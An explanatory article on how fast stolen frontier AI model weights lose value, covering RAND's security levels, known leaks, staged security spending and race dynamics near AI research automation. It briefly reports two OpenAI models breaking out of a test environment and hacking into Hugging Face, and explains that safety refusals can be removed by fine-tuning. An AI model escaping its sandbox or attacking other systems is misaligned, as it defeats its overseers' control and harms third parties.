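# Stolen AI model weights: how fast they lose value, and whether each new generation gives labs a second chance

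## What a thief gets with stolen model weights

A finished artificial intelligence model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with this file and computers powerful enough to run it has the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models. They mostly keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download.

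Legislators, security researchers and AI companies worry that a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service will copy a model's secret weights. They disagree about how much such a theft would matter, largely because AI models age so fast that a copy taken this year may be well behind the best models next year.

### Expensive to make, cheap to run

A language model starts as a fixed arrangement of calculations, called its architecture, filled with more or less random numbers, called weights. During training, computers feed the model trillions of word fragments, measure how badly it guesses each next one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. What the model learns is stored only in the weights.

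A thief who steals a model's weights avoids all the costs of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 specialists for its report on protecting weights, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing). Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that such figures leave out talent and infrastructure, and that costs were still rising quickly.

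Running a trained model takes inference compute, the computing power used to generate answers. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write (four tokens make about three words). At that rate, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty for a thief, because frontier weights run to terabytes. Even a single copy needs specialised hardware, and running many thousands at once takes a data centre. A shortage of inference compute therefore limits how much a thief can use a model more than whether they can use it at all.

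RAND lists only one other requirement, knowledge of the architecture. That is a much smaller secret than the weights, and more employees need to know it. A thief may also be able to work it out from the structure of the file, though Nevo cautions that this does not always work completely.

### Why the developer's controls stop working

Customers of a closed model don't get its weights. They send requests to the company's servers, where the model runs, so the company can monitor their use and ban them. Anthropic banned accounts in 2026 after finding that they had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits the discovery partly to Claude running only on systems the company oversees. A thief runs the model on other machines, so the developer can't monitor its use or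 cut off access.

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals do carry over to a stolen copy because they come from the weights. But the holder can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and this costs far less than the original training. Nevo concludes that once an attacker has the weights, almost nothing is left to prevent abuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". A thief can alter a stolen model in the same way that anyone can alter a published one, so experience with open-weight models is a fair guide to what a thief could do.

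How much a thief gains over an ordinary customer depends on how well the developer's controls work. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the leading American companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success", partly because strict controls make a product harder to use. Someone who can already get past these controls gains less from stealing the weights. But a thief may also get a model that no customer can rent. In April, Andrew Lohn (2026) gave a US commission on relations with China the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had drawn much attention from cybersecurity specialists but that outsiders could not try. He said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

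After a theft, the developer still has the original weights but cannot disable the stolen copy, whereas a company can change a stolen password or repair a software flaw that a hacker has learned of. The stolen file runs without the developer's permission, every duplicate is as good as the first, and police who seize one server cannot know how many others hold the same file. In RAND's view, guarding any particular copy has no value once the weights are public. However, the thief receives none of the developer's later improvements, so the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it.

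### Weights, methods and outputs

A thief can steal an AI lab's model weights or its research methods. Weights are the finished model, and a thief who has them can run that model immediately without knowing how to make another. Research methods, also called algorithmic secrets, are the unpublished techniques a lab uses to train its models. A thief who has only these still needs chips, data and money for a training run, but can apply the knowledge to every later model.

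Methods are also much harder to guard. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean (2025) estimates that an attacker would have to smuggle out about two terabytes of data to steal a frontier model's weights, but only about one kilobyte, less than a page of text, to steal a useful share of a month's most important research insights. By these figures the weights are about two billion times larger, though Dean gives the ratio as a million. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, so a rival might get them by hiring one of those employees. His figures are informed guesses, but the difference in size is so large that errors in them would hardly matter.

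The third kind of loss, distillation, requires no break-in. A developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, which it can collect by posing as an ordinary customer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November 2026, attributed much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to capabilities extracted from American ones. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities but not its weights. The victim also has a chance to detect the collection and cut it off, which is no longer possible once weights have been stolen.

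### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined a matching security level for each class to describe how well a lab protects its weights. Dean restates the classes as follows.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Their approximate means |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
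| SL3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

RAND describes the classes as points on a continuum, so a lab may fall between two levels. The step up to SL3 is difficult because it requires defending against insiders. Nevo gives the example of a lab head who is 98% sure of each of 50 employees, all of whom can read the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 50 leaks them is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. Better security against outsiders doesn't reduce this risk, so the practical remedy is to let far fewer people read the weights.

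### What is publicly known of actual thefts

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and asked them to describe their defences. He argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known thefts of weights by malicious actors in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the agency's machine-translated French version of her story.

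In 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither resembles the theft Khanna worries about, in which a state secretly copies a leading lab's best model. No confirmed example of that appears to be public.

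None of the companies had responded to Reuters when it published its story, and no reply to Khanna seems to have become public since. Senators had already sent nine questions to nine companies in April, with a deadline of 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). One question was how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese theft of their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats. The companies' answers do not seem to be public either.

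Anthropic has made the most informative disclosures since September, and they concern precautions. Its filing for a stock market listing, made public on 26 October, revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the training of its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific security incident prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he also ruled out a credible concern that an incident had occurred. This is a fairly strong denial, but it comes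 from the company itself and covers only one of the five.

The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a careful theft. Both of RAND's examples came to light because the models leaked, and a spy agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. Skilled intruders can also stay hidden for a long time. In the SolarWinds hack, according to Nevo, attackers whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence planted malware in more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had undetected access for about 14 months. Even afterwards, he notes, outsiders did not fully learn what the hackers took, because governments classify such details and companies play them down.

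The short list of reported thefts also doesn't show that model weights are well protected. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" against a determined Chinese effort, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. If he is right, either no such effort has happened yet or nobody has reported one.

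### Three ways for a stolen model to lose value

People who say a stolen model loses value quickly may be measuring that value in any of three ways, and the results for the same model can differ widely.

One measure of a stolen model's value is how far it is behind the newest model. It falls behind as soon as its developer or a competitor builds a clearly better one. This is the measure that matters to a company selling access, whose customers can go elsewhere, and to a government that wants its country to have the best AI.

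Another way to value stolen weights is to compare them with what the thief could have had anyway. The thief's head start is the time between the theft and when the thief would have had an equal model without stealing, either by building one or by downloading an open-weight one. Suppose a state's own developers trail the frontier by nine months. If its spies take a model on the day it is finished, the head start is nine months. If they take it four months later, the head start is five months. A criminal group with no developers of its own has to wait for an open-weight model of equal ability, so the same theft may give it a longer head start. The head start can also continue after the stolen model is no longer the best available. In the nine-month case, the victim might release a better model after three months, and the thief would still have six months of its head start left.

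The last measure of a stolen model's value is the harm it can do, which other models affect only indirectly. A model that can guide an unskilled person through making a weapon can still do so after a better model appears. This is why Nevo, when asked whether the next generation makes a stolen model worthless, named abuse as his main concern. This kind of value falls as defenses improve, for instance when software companies fix the flaws the model can find, and it can fall quickly for some dangers and hardly at all for others.

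Some people argue that a stolen model soon loses its value, so a lab that suffers a theft today has time to improve its security before it builds models that would be dangerous to lose. Others argue that a single theft could be decisive if it happened near the point where AI can do most AI research, and that even an earlier theft would help the thief reach that point sooner.

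## The view that a stolen model is a temporary loss

The argument that a lab can treat a theft as an expensive lesson has five premises:

1. A model's strategic value lies in being at or near the frontier.
2. The frontier moves within months, so a copy soon falls behind.
3. The thief gets a copy of one model, not the ability to make the next one.
4. The lab notices the theft and improves its security.
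5. The models that could do irreversible damage come later, after the lab has made these improvements.

If all five are true, the theft shortens the lab's lead by some months, and the lab learns how to protect the models that matter most.

Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print. The closest version is an objection that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines and rejects in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The objection is that the theft of GPT-4 doesn't matter and that labs have a few years before they need to protect AGI. The argument's individual premises have support, though much of it comes from people who want stronger security now.

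### The best case for each premise

Some company leaders talk as if being near the frontier is what counts. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a manifesto that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. He was arguing against government intervention, not discussing theft, but if one month matters that much, a six-month-old copy has lost a good part of its strategic value.

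A thief would probably also struggle to make money from a stolen model. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips, and too small an operation, to match OpenAI's prices for access to a model. A thief might be able to compete with an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on sale, but Banerjee expects that the victim would then release its own best model and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though he doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Running a public service would also expose the thief, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on a suspicious competitor's model.

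Banerjee calls his post hastily written. His point about profit applies only to thieves who need paying customers, and he also lists governments that want a model for their own research and attackers who want to remove its safeguards and misuse it.

Stolen weights could also lose value if labs stop making training runs much larger and instead spend more computing power on each answer, a possibility Toby Ord considers in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A thief would then save only the cost of training a model of roughly fixed ability, which Ord, citing Epoch AI, says falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 would shrink to about $5 million in two years. The thief would also have to pay to run the model, which would cost far more than the training they avoided if they ran it at the scale on which people use leading models. Miles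 Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, instead expected training runs to keep getting more expensive, in which case each new model would save a thief more than the last. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he predicted that training runs would soon cost more than the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

It is easier to argue that the frontier moves within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If this lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as good as a newly stolen one within a year of the theft.

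Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that stealing a model doesn't give the thief the ability to make the next one. He wrote in 2024 that protecting weights "doesn't matter that much right now" because GPT-4 would do little for the Chinese government without its recipe, meaning the research methods behind it. He thought labs should already be guarding those methods. Banerjee agrees that weights reveal little about how a lab made a model beyond its architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on the lab's own internal documents, since a thief might get the secrets out by asking the model. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. This is the more serious problem because it applies to almost any skilled intruder.

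Banerjee expects a lab that discovers a theft to tighten security so much that the attackers might have only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. A recent incident gives some support to the idea that labs react. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Conger, in *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI responded with strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the vulnerabilities. However, nobody had stolen weights from OpenAI, and Hugging Face had detected the break-in and announced it the week before. A lab has much less to react to when a spy agency quietly copies a file. Brundage notes that a company may suffer no consequences from a hack the public never hears of, which weakens its motive for expensive repairs.

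Zuckerberg has suggested that such repairs would not be enough. TIME reported in 2024 that he thought closing off models would not keep them from China, since most technology companies were far from having the security to prevent a theft. This is also a reason not to worry much about any single theft, but it contradicts the claim that labs get a second chance, because if he is right, China can steal the dangerous models as well.

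The best evidence that the dangerous models are still to come is that no irreversible catastrophe is known to have followed the release of powerful open-weight models. If these trail the frontier by less than a year, anyone can now download roughly what was the frontier a year ago. But this is weak evidence about the newest models, which are the ones a thief would want. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting weights would "really matter in a few years", and more than two years have passed since. The blog AI Lab Watch also says that strong security "isn't yet necessary", but that labs should have SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, before AI can greatly speed up AI research.

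### The case for spending on security in stages

If a stolen model is only a temporary loss, labs have an economic reason to hold back on security. Early protection guards models that will soon matter little, and it slows the research that makes them obsolete. Brundage explains that when fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and when a lab splits up information about its methods, fewer people look at each problem. When he wrote, no company led its closest rival by more than a few months, so he thought a measure that halved research speed would be commercially impossible. Companies therefore tighten security gradually.

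Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled when this kind of waiting makes sense. In their model, a firm faces 25 possible kinds of attack and is unsure which is the cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows, and always uses the cheapest one that the firm has left open. With moderate uncertainty, a firm that must buy all its protection at the start buys 12 defences. A firm that can add more later starts with 9 and learns from attacks what it has missed. This second firm suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but it earns a return of 52.8% on its security spending instead of 31.2%. When uncertainty is much greater, the firm that can buy only once doesn't know where to begin and buys nothing, while the firm that can add more later still starts with 7 defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be "quite rational to under-invest in security until threats are realized".

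Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, reached a similar result for a defender that starts with no knowledge of its own weak points. After each attack, the defender moves part of its budget to the route the attacker used. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system.

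Both results depend on conditions that a lab may not meet. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs the firm $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the firm can survive many attacks and learn from each. Barth and colleagues explicitly require that no single attack be catastrophic. They also assume that the defender sees the attacks and can move its budget around without penalty. A lab can reassign security staff fairly easily, but it can't easily add strong protection to a data centre built without it. Their defender also needs many rounds to learn. Halving its remaining disadvantage takes about twice as many rounds, and a lab may release only a few generations before a dangerous one. Failed break-ins would help a lab learn faster, provided it detects them.

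The lab also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Böhme and Moore point out that their model leaves out harm to the public, so waiting may be sensible for the firm but still bad policy. Attackers also adapt, but the Gordon-Loeb model, a standard guide to security spending, includes only the defender's choices. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender facing an attacker who chooses a strategy should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon-Loeb level.

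Aschenbrenner gives two other reasons not to wait. A security measure that slows research by 10% may hurt a lab that adopts it alone, but he thinks the country is better off if every lab accepts the delay, since keeping 90% of the speed is better than having rivals steal all the progress. He also expects the government to demand extreme security eventually, and a lab that has built up to it gradually would lose less research time than one starting from nothing. The second reason matters more for the economics. Strict rules on access slow research every month they are in force, so delaying them saves research time. But a lab that buys secure buildings and hardware this year can also use them to protect next year's model.

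AI Lab Watch proposes a compromise in which labs would not operate at SL5 yet, but would do the slow preparation needed to switch to it quickly. It thinks this preparation takes at least a couple of years. Labs would start with work that AI is unlikely to speed up and leave some of the rest until better models can help. This seems the most defensible form of staged spending, since it delays the monthly cost of SL5 but not the construction. However, a lab would have to spend heavily before it had learned anything from a theft.

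### Where the argument could fail

A lab gets its second chance only if all five premises are true. If a model is valuable for the damage it can do as well as for its rank, a thief can go on using it long after better ones appear. If progress slows, the copy stays competitive. If the thief can use the copy to build a successor, the copy's age matters little. A lab that never notices the theft learns nothing from it, and if the stolen model can already do irreversible damage, the lab learns too late. The first three premises are enough for the more modest conclusion that the thief's strategic advantage will fade, whether or not the lab learns anything.

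The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all of them were true. Being 80% confident in the conclusion would require being nearly 96% confident in each premise.

Two of the premises are in tension. Fast progress makes a stolen copy obsolete sooner, but it also brings the dangerous models sooner and leaves the lab less time to fix its security. If a new generation appears every four months and the dangerous one is three generations away, the lab has a year to discover the theft and make repairs. The SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for about 14 months, so a lab that took as long to notice would still be unaware of the theft when the dangerous model was finished. With a new generation every year, the lab would have three years, but the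 stolen model would stay competitive for much longer.

The theft of one generation may also make the theft of the next more likely, whereas the argument is based on the two being independent, apart from what the lab learns in between. Malware or a disloyal employee may still be in place. A thief may even use the stolen model to attack the lab again, which is plausible now that two OpenAI models have hacked into another company.

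A theft is also evidence that the lab's security was worse than people thought. In an invented example, a lab's security is equally likely to be weak, with a 60% risk of theft per generation, or strong, with a 10% risk. Before any theft, the overall risk is 35%. After one, the chance that the security is weak rises to about 86%, and the risk for the next generation rises to about 53%. The lab would have to cut its risk by a third just to bring the estimate back to 35%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a theft raises the estimated risk whenever outsiders are unsure how good a lab's security is.

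Four of the premises are factual claims about how fast the frontier moves, how much a thief can build on a copy, whether labs notice thefts and repair their defences, and when models capable of irreversible damage arrive. The claim that a model's value lies in being near the frontier depends partly on which kind of value one counts. If the harm a stolen model can do counts too, the factual question is how long the model can still do it.

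## The view that one theft near the threshold would be decisive

A stolen model loses value because its developer goes on to build better ones and the thief can't. A model that could do AI research would change this, since anyone who held a copy could use it to do the research for a better one. It would then hardly matter that the stolen copy was out of date.

### When a model can build its successor

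The research automation threshold is the point at which a model can do most AI research itself, greatly speeding up the development of its successors. There is no agreed test for it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with 20 participants, proposes two thresholds. A lab reaches the lower one when giving up its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Agents reach the higher one if they could improve themselves or other systems, within about a year, to the point where these could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to make these improvements with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills.

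The higher threshold matters more for theft. A thief who takes a model at the lower threshold still needs good researchers for whatever the model can't do. Clymer and colleagues warn that attackers who steal a model past the higher threshold could build more powerful systems "without needing to build up a talented workforce of human researchers". A stolen model could also become more dangerous after the theft, so testing it on the day it was taken would not show how much the lab had lost.

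They describe two ways this could work. An agent might find better training algorithms, which would produce a better agent, which would find better algorithms still. Or a model might write its own training material, learn from it and then write better material. Toby Ord describes a version of the second in a revised edition of his essay *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The developer lets a model think for longer, which improves its answers, and then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra thinking. The developer repeats this many times.

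Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way, starting with no knowledge of how to play well. After 36 hours it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to zero. But Go has a clear winner, which gave the program a reliable score to learn from, and much AI research has no such score. Ord writes that it is "not at all clear" that the method will work for language models, and that the lack of any success by October 2025 is a reason for doubt. Clymer and colleagues also call both routes speculative and accept that AI may never pass the higher threshold.

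The definition also requires agents to improve "with little compute", but this can mean up to 100 times what frontier developers use for training. No criminal group has that much, and few states do. A model could therefore pass the higher threshold and still not help most thieves build a successor.

### How a theft could start a race

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress he expects once AI does AI research. China could use the copy immediately, even if its own labs had been far behind, and the United States would lose its lead. Both countries would then race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks a lead of a few months could bring a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of that work,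 he says the country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers inventing new technologies day and night.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States might not stay ahead after a theft. He says China might build data centres faster and take fewer precautions, so an equal model could be enough for it to win. Even a narrow American victory would be dangerous, he adds, because a lead of one or two months, unlike one of one or two years, would leave no time to make superintelligence safe.

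His second reply is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on the thief winning. AI safety researchers debating the question online have described how this could happen through a series of ordinary decisions. In their scenario, a lab with weak security builds a model that speeds up its research tenfold, and goes ahead for commercial reasons despite the risk of theft. China steals the model at once. The American government then takes charge of the lab's security, and nobody steals any later model. But the stolen model makes China's own research much faster, so the American government hurries towards superintelligence to stay ahead.

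In this sequence the lab gets its second chance. It finds out about the theft, and its new security keeps the more dangerous models from being stolen. But the lab can't recover the time it lost. Strong security before the theft would have left the United States with a longer lead and a better position to negotiate a slowdown.

A lab in a hurry may not stop to fix poor security before going further, so poor security may not slow the race the way some people hope. Pausing then would also be worse than pausing later, when the lab would have more capable AI to help with safety work.

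"Tenfold" here could mean that AI progress becomes ten times faster, or that the lab gets the equivalent of ten times as many researchers. The difference is large if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. In that case, even a model that did nearly all of a lab's research might speed up progress only modestly, and stealing it would be less of a disaster.

### How much time the leader would lose

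In a numerical example from the same online debate, a leading country or company has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. The leader needs two more steps to reach superintelligence, and each takes four months if it uses all its computing power. Its rival has a fifth as much computing power, so each step takes the rival 20 months. Without a theft, the rival would also need about 18 months to build a model equal to the leader's present one.

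On these central estimates, the leader finishes in 8 months. The rival finishes in 58 months without the theft (18 + 20 + 20) and in 40 with it. The leader wins easily either way, so the theft would be far from decisive if everyone knew these figures.

However, neither side knows these figures. The leader thinks there is an 80% chance that each of its own steps will take two to eight months. It knows less about its rival, so its 80% range for each of the rival's steps is much wider, at 5 to 80 months. Its 80% range for how long the rival would take to build an equal model without stealing is 12 to 24 months. A cautious leader plans around the low end of its ranges for the rival. In the original example, this leaves it 17 months without the theft (12 + 5) and only 5 with it. The rival is just as uncertain about the leader, and thinks the leader might finish a step in one month.

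Those totals include only one of the rival's two steps. With both included, the leader has at least 22 months before the rival could finish if there is no theft, and at least 10 if there is one. This correction makes the theft look less alarming, but the leader still loses 12 months. That loss matters because the leader's own two steps could take up to 16 months if both ran slow. Even then, the leader would finish before the rival's earliest date without a theft, but might not with one.

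A rough calculation of the rival's chance of winning assumes that the two sides' speeds are independent and that each follows a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. It also assumes that a side that is slow at one step is equally slow at the next, and that the time the rival needs to build an equal model is fixed at 18 months. If the leader spends half its computing power on safety, its two steps take 16 months instead of 8.

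| | Without the theft | With the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rival finishes, central estimate | 58 months | 40 months |
| Earliest finish the leader plans for, original example | 17 months | 5 months |
| Earliest finish the leader plans for, both steps included | 22 months | 10 months |
| Chance the rival finishes first if the leader goes at full speed | about 0.3% | about 9% |
| Chance the rival finishes first if the leader spends half its computing power on safety | about 4% | about 22% |

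These percentages depend on invented figures, but the pattern helps explain the worry. Spending half its computing power on safety raises the leader's chance of losing by about 4 percentage points without a theft and by about 13 points after one. A leader that badly fears losing will be tempted to spend less on safety, even though it would probably win anyway.

These percentages are probably too high in one respect, because any steps that turn out to be hard will be hard for both sides. A rival with the same model and a fifth of the leader's computing power would take about five times as long however hard the steps were, so it would lose to any leader working at full speed. It could win only if it had something the leader didn't know about, such as hidden data centres or better research methods, or if the leader slowed down a great deal. Good intelligence about the rival's chips could therefore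 do much to reassure the leader after a theft.

The leader in the example also knows about the theft. If it didn't, it would feel no new pressure to hurry, but it would overestimate how much time it had. It might spend 16 months on the two steps, believing it had at least 22, when the rival could finish in 10. Discovering a theft therefore helps a lab judge its lead, but it may also start the race.

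### Whether China has enough chips

The example assumes the rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power, which is fairly realistic for China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That figure adds up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented from Western companies. A separate estimate, based on how much computing work Chinese AI seems to need, came to 2.8 million, though its author says it involves a good deal of guesswork.

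Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, which would give China about 13%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies a slightly lower share, about 10%. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which would therefore be around 2 million. American cloud companies own about 16 million, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so China has roughly a sixth to an eighth as much.

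Rented chips make these figures much less certain. The same analysis estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. But a government that ran a stolen American model in an American company's data centre would risk the owner discovering it or cutting off access, so chips inside China are probably a better measure of the computing power a secret project could use.

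Comparing countries' total computing power can also mislead, because a theft might put a single company in competition with a whole country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. China has about 1.6 times as many as OpenAI, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

Suppose the leader in the earlier example is OpenAI, and its two steps would take 8 months with all 1.7 million chips. If China put all its chips into one project with a stolen copy, it would finish in about 5 months and win. With half its chips, it would need about 10 months and narrowly lose. Neither case is very likely, because China's chips are spread among many companies that use them for other things. The time needed also may not shrink in proportion to the number of chips. But by this calculation, China's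 disadvantage in chips protects an American lab only if China can't concentrate its resources, or if the American government is willing to concentrate its own.

China's share could also grow. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build data centres on the scale of 100 gigawatts much more easily than the United States. If he is right, a later theft will be more dangerous, even apart from the models becoming more capable.

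Ord expects high running costs to make stolen weights less valuable, and these costs would also limit how many automated researchers a thief could use. The computers that train a frontier model can usually run many copies of it at once, and Ord cites Amodei's estimate of "millions". If each copy needed 100 times as much thinking per question, the same chips could run only 1% as many.

If each automated researcher needed a hundred times as much computing to do its thinking, a group that could otherwise have run 100 of them could run only one. This is a good reason to worry less about thieves with few chips. It is less reassuring about China, because the victim would need the extra computing too. If an American lab could otherwise have run a million automated researchers and China 200,000, they would be left with 10,000 and 2,000, which is still a ratio of five to one. The change might delay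 the intelligence explosion for both, but it wouldn't put China further behind. Ord says only that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat".

He also makes an exception for thieves who need excellent answers to just a few questions, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. They could run the model for a very long time on each one, so a small group with few chips might do great harm with a stolen model without building a better one.

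### Whether a theft could calm a race

Some AI safety researchers doubt that preventing theft would make a race safer, partly because rivals would be unsure of each other's progress. Suppose that two countries have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be disastrous, each will speed up, see the other doing the same, and speed up again. If they could look at each other's models, they would know that they were level and might both slow down. On this view, it might be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models, even if they got it by stealing.

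Supporters of this view draw a comparison with nuclear arms control, in which countries that can count each other's weapons have less reason to build more. Three important differences weaken the comparison. Inspectors can count missiles without acquiring any, whereas stealing a model gives the thief the model. A model past the research automation threshold could also help to build the next one, while missiles do little to help a country make more. And each side in an AI race may think that one more improvement would be decisive, but another thousand warheads make little difference to a country that already has several thousand.

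If both sides had the same model, the outcome might depend mainly on who had more chips. People who think chips matter much more than weights find the nuclear comparison more convincing, because chips, like missiles, can't be copied, and large data centres are hard to hide. But if they're right, it would be most useful for each side to inspect the other's data centres, which wouldn't require stealing anything.

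A theft is also a poor way for two countries to reassure each other. The thief learns how good the victim's model is, but the victim learns nothing about the thief's and may not know about the theft. The thief's information soon goes out of date, because the copy reveals nothing about what the lab builds afterward. Thefts would reassure both countries only if each regularly stole from the other and both governments knew about it.

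Letting a rival use a model over the internet would avoid handing over the weights. But the rival couldn't be sure that it was using the owner's best model, or that the owner hadn't deliberately made the model look weaker. A government that feared a trick might reasonably prefer a stolen copy, which it could test as it liked, though it still wouldn't know whether it had stolen the best model.

Better information doesn't always make a race safer either. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a game-theory paper about companies racing towards a disaster that they can avoid only by stopping. The companies always race until the disaster happens if trust is low, while two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster happens.

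In this middle range, a moderate improvement in transparency can make things worse. A company that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped loses less by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both companies wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes stable again only when they can detect each other's behaviour very quickly. A single theft doesn't provide that kind of monitoring, because it reveals what a lab had built by a certain date, while a rival deciding whether to stop needs to know what the lab is doing now.

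Strong security might also encourage racing by making victory more valuable. A country that expects its rival to steal whatever it builds has less reason to hurry, because it won't keep its lead for long. For the same reason, the rival has less to fear from coming second. Suppose the loser has a probability *p* of quickly stealing the winner's model, which would put both countries in the same position. The gain from winning instead of losing is then (1 − *p*) times what it would be if theft were impossible. If better security reduces *p* from 80% to 10%, the gain rises from 20% of its full value to 90%, so the reason to race becomes four and a half times as strong.

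This argument works best for a theft after the race is over. A theft during the race narrows the gap while there is still something to win, which puts more pressure on the leader to cut back on safety. The formula also assumes that the thief ends up equal to the victim, which wouldn't happen if the thief had far fewer chips. And a lab that mainly competes for customers may hardly consider foreign spies when it decides how fast to go, in which case it would race whether its security was good or bad.

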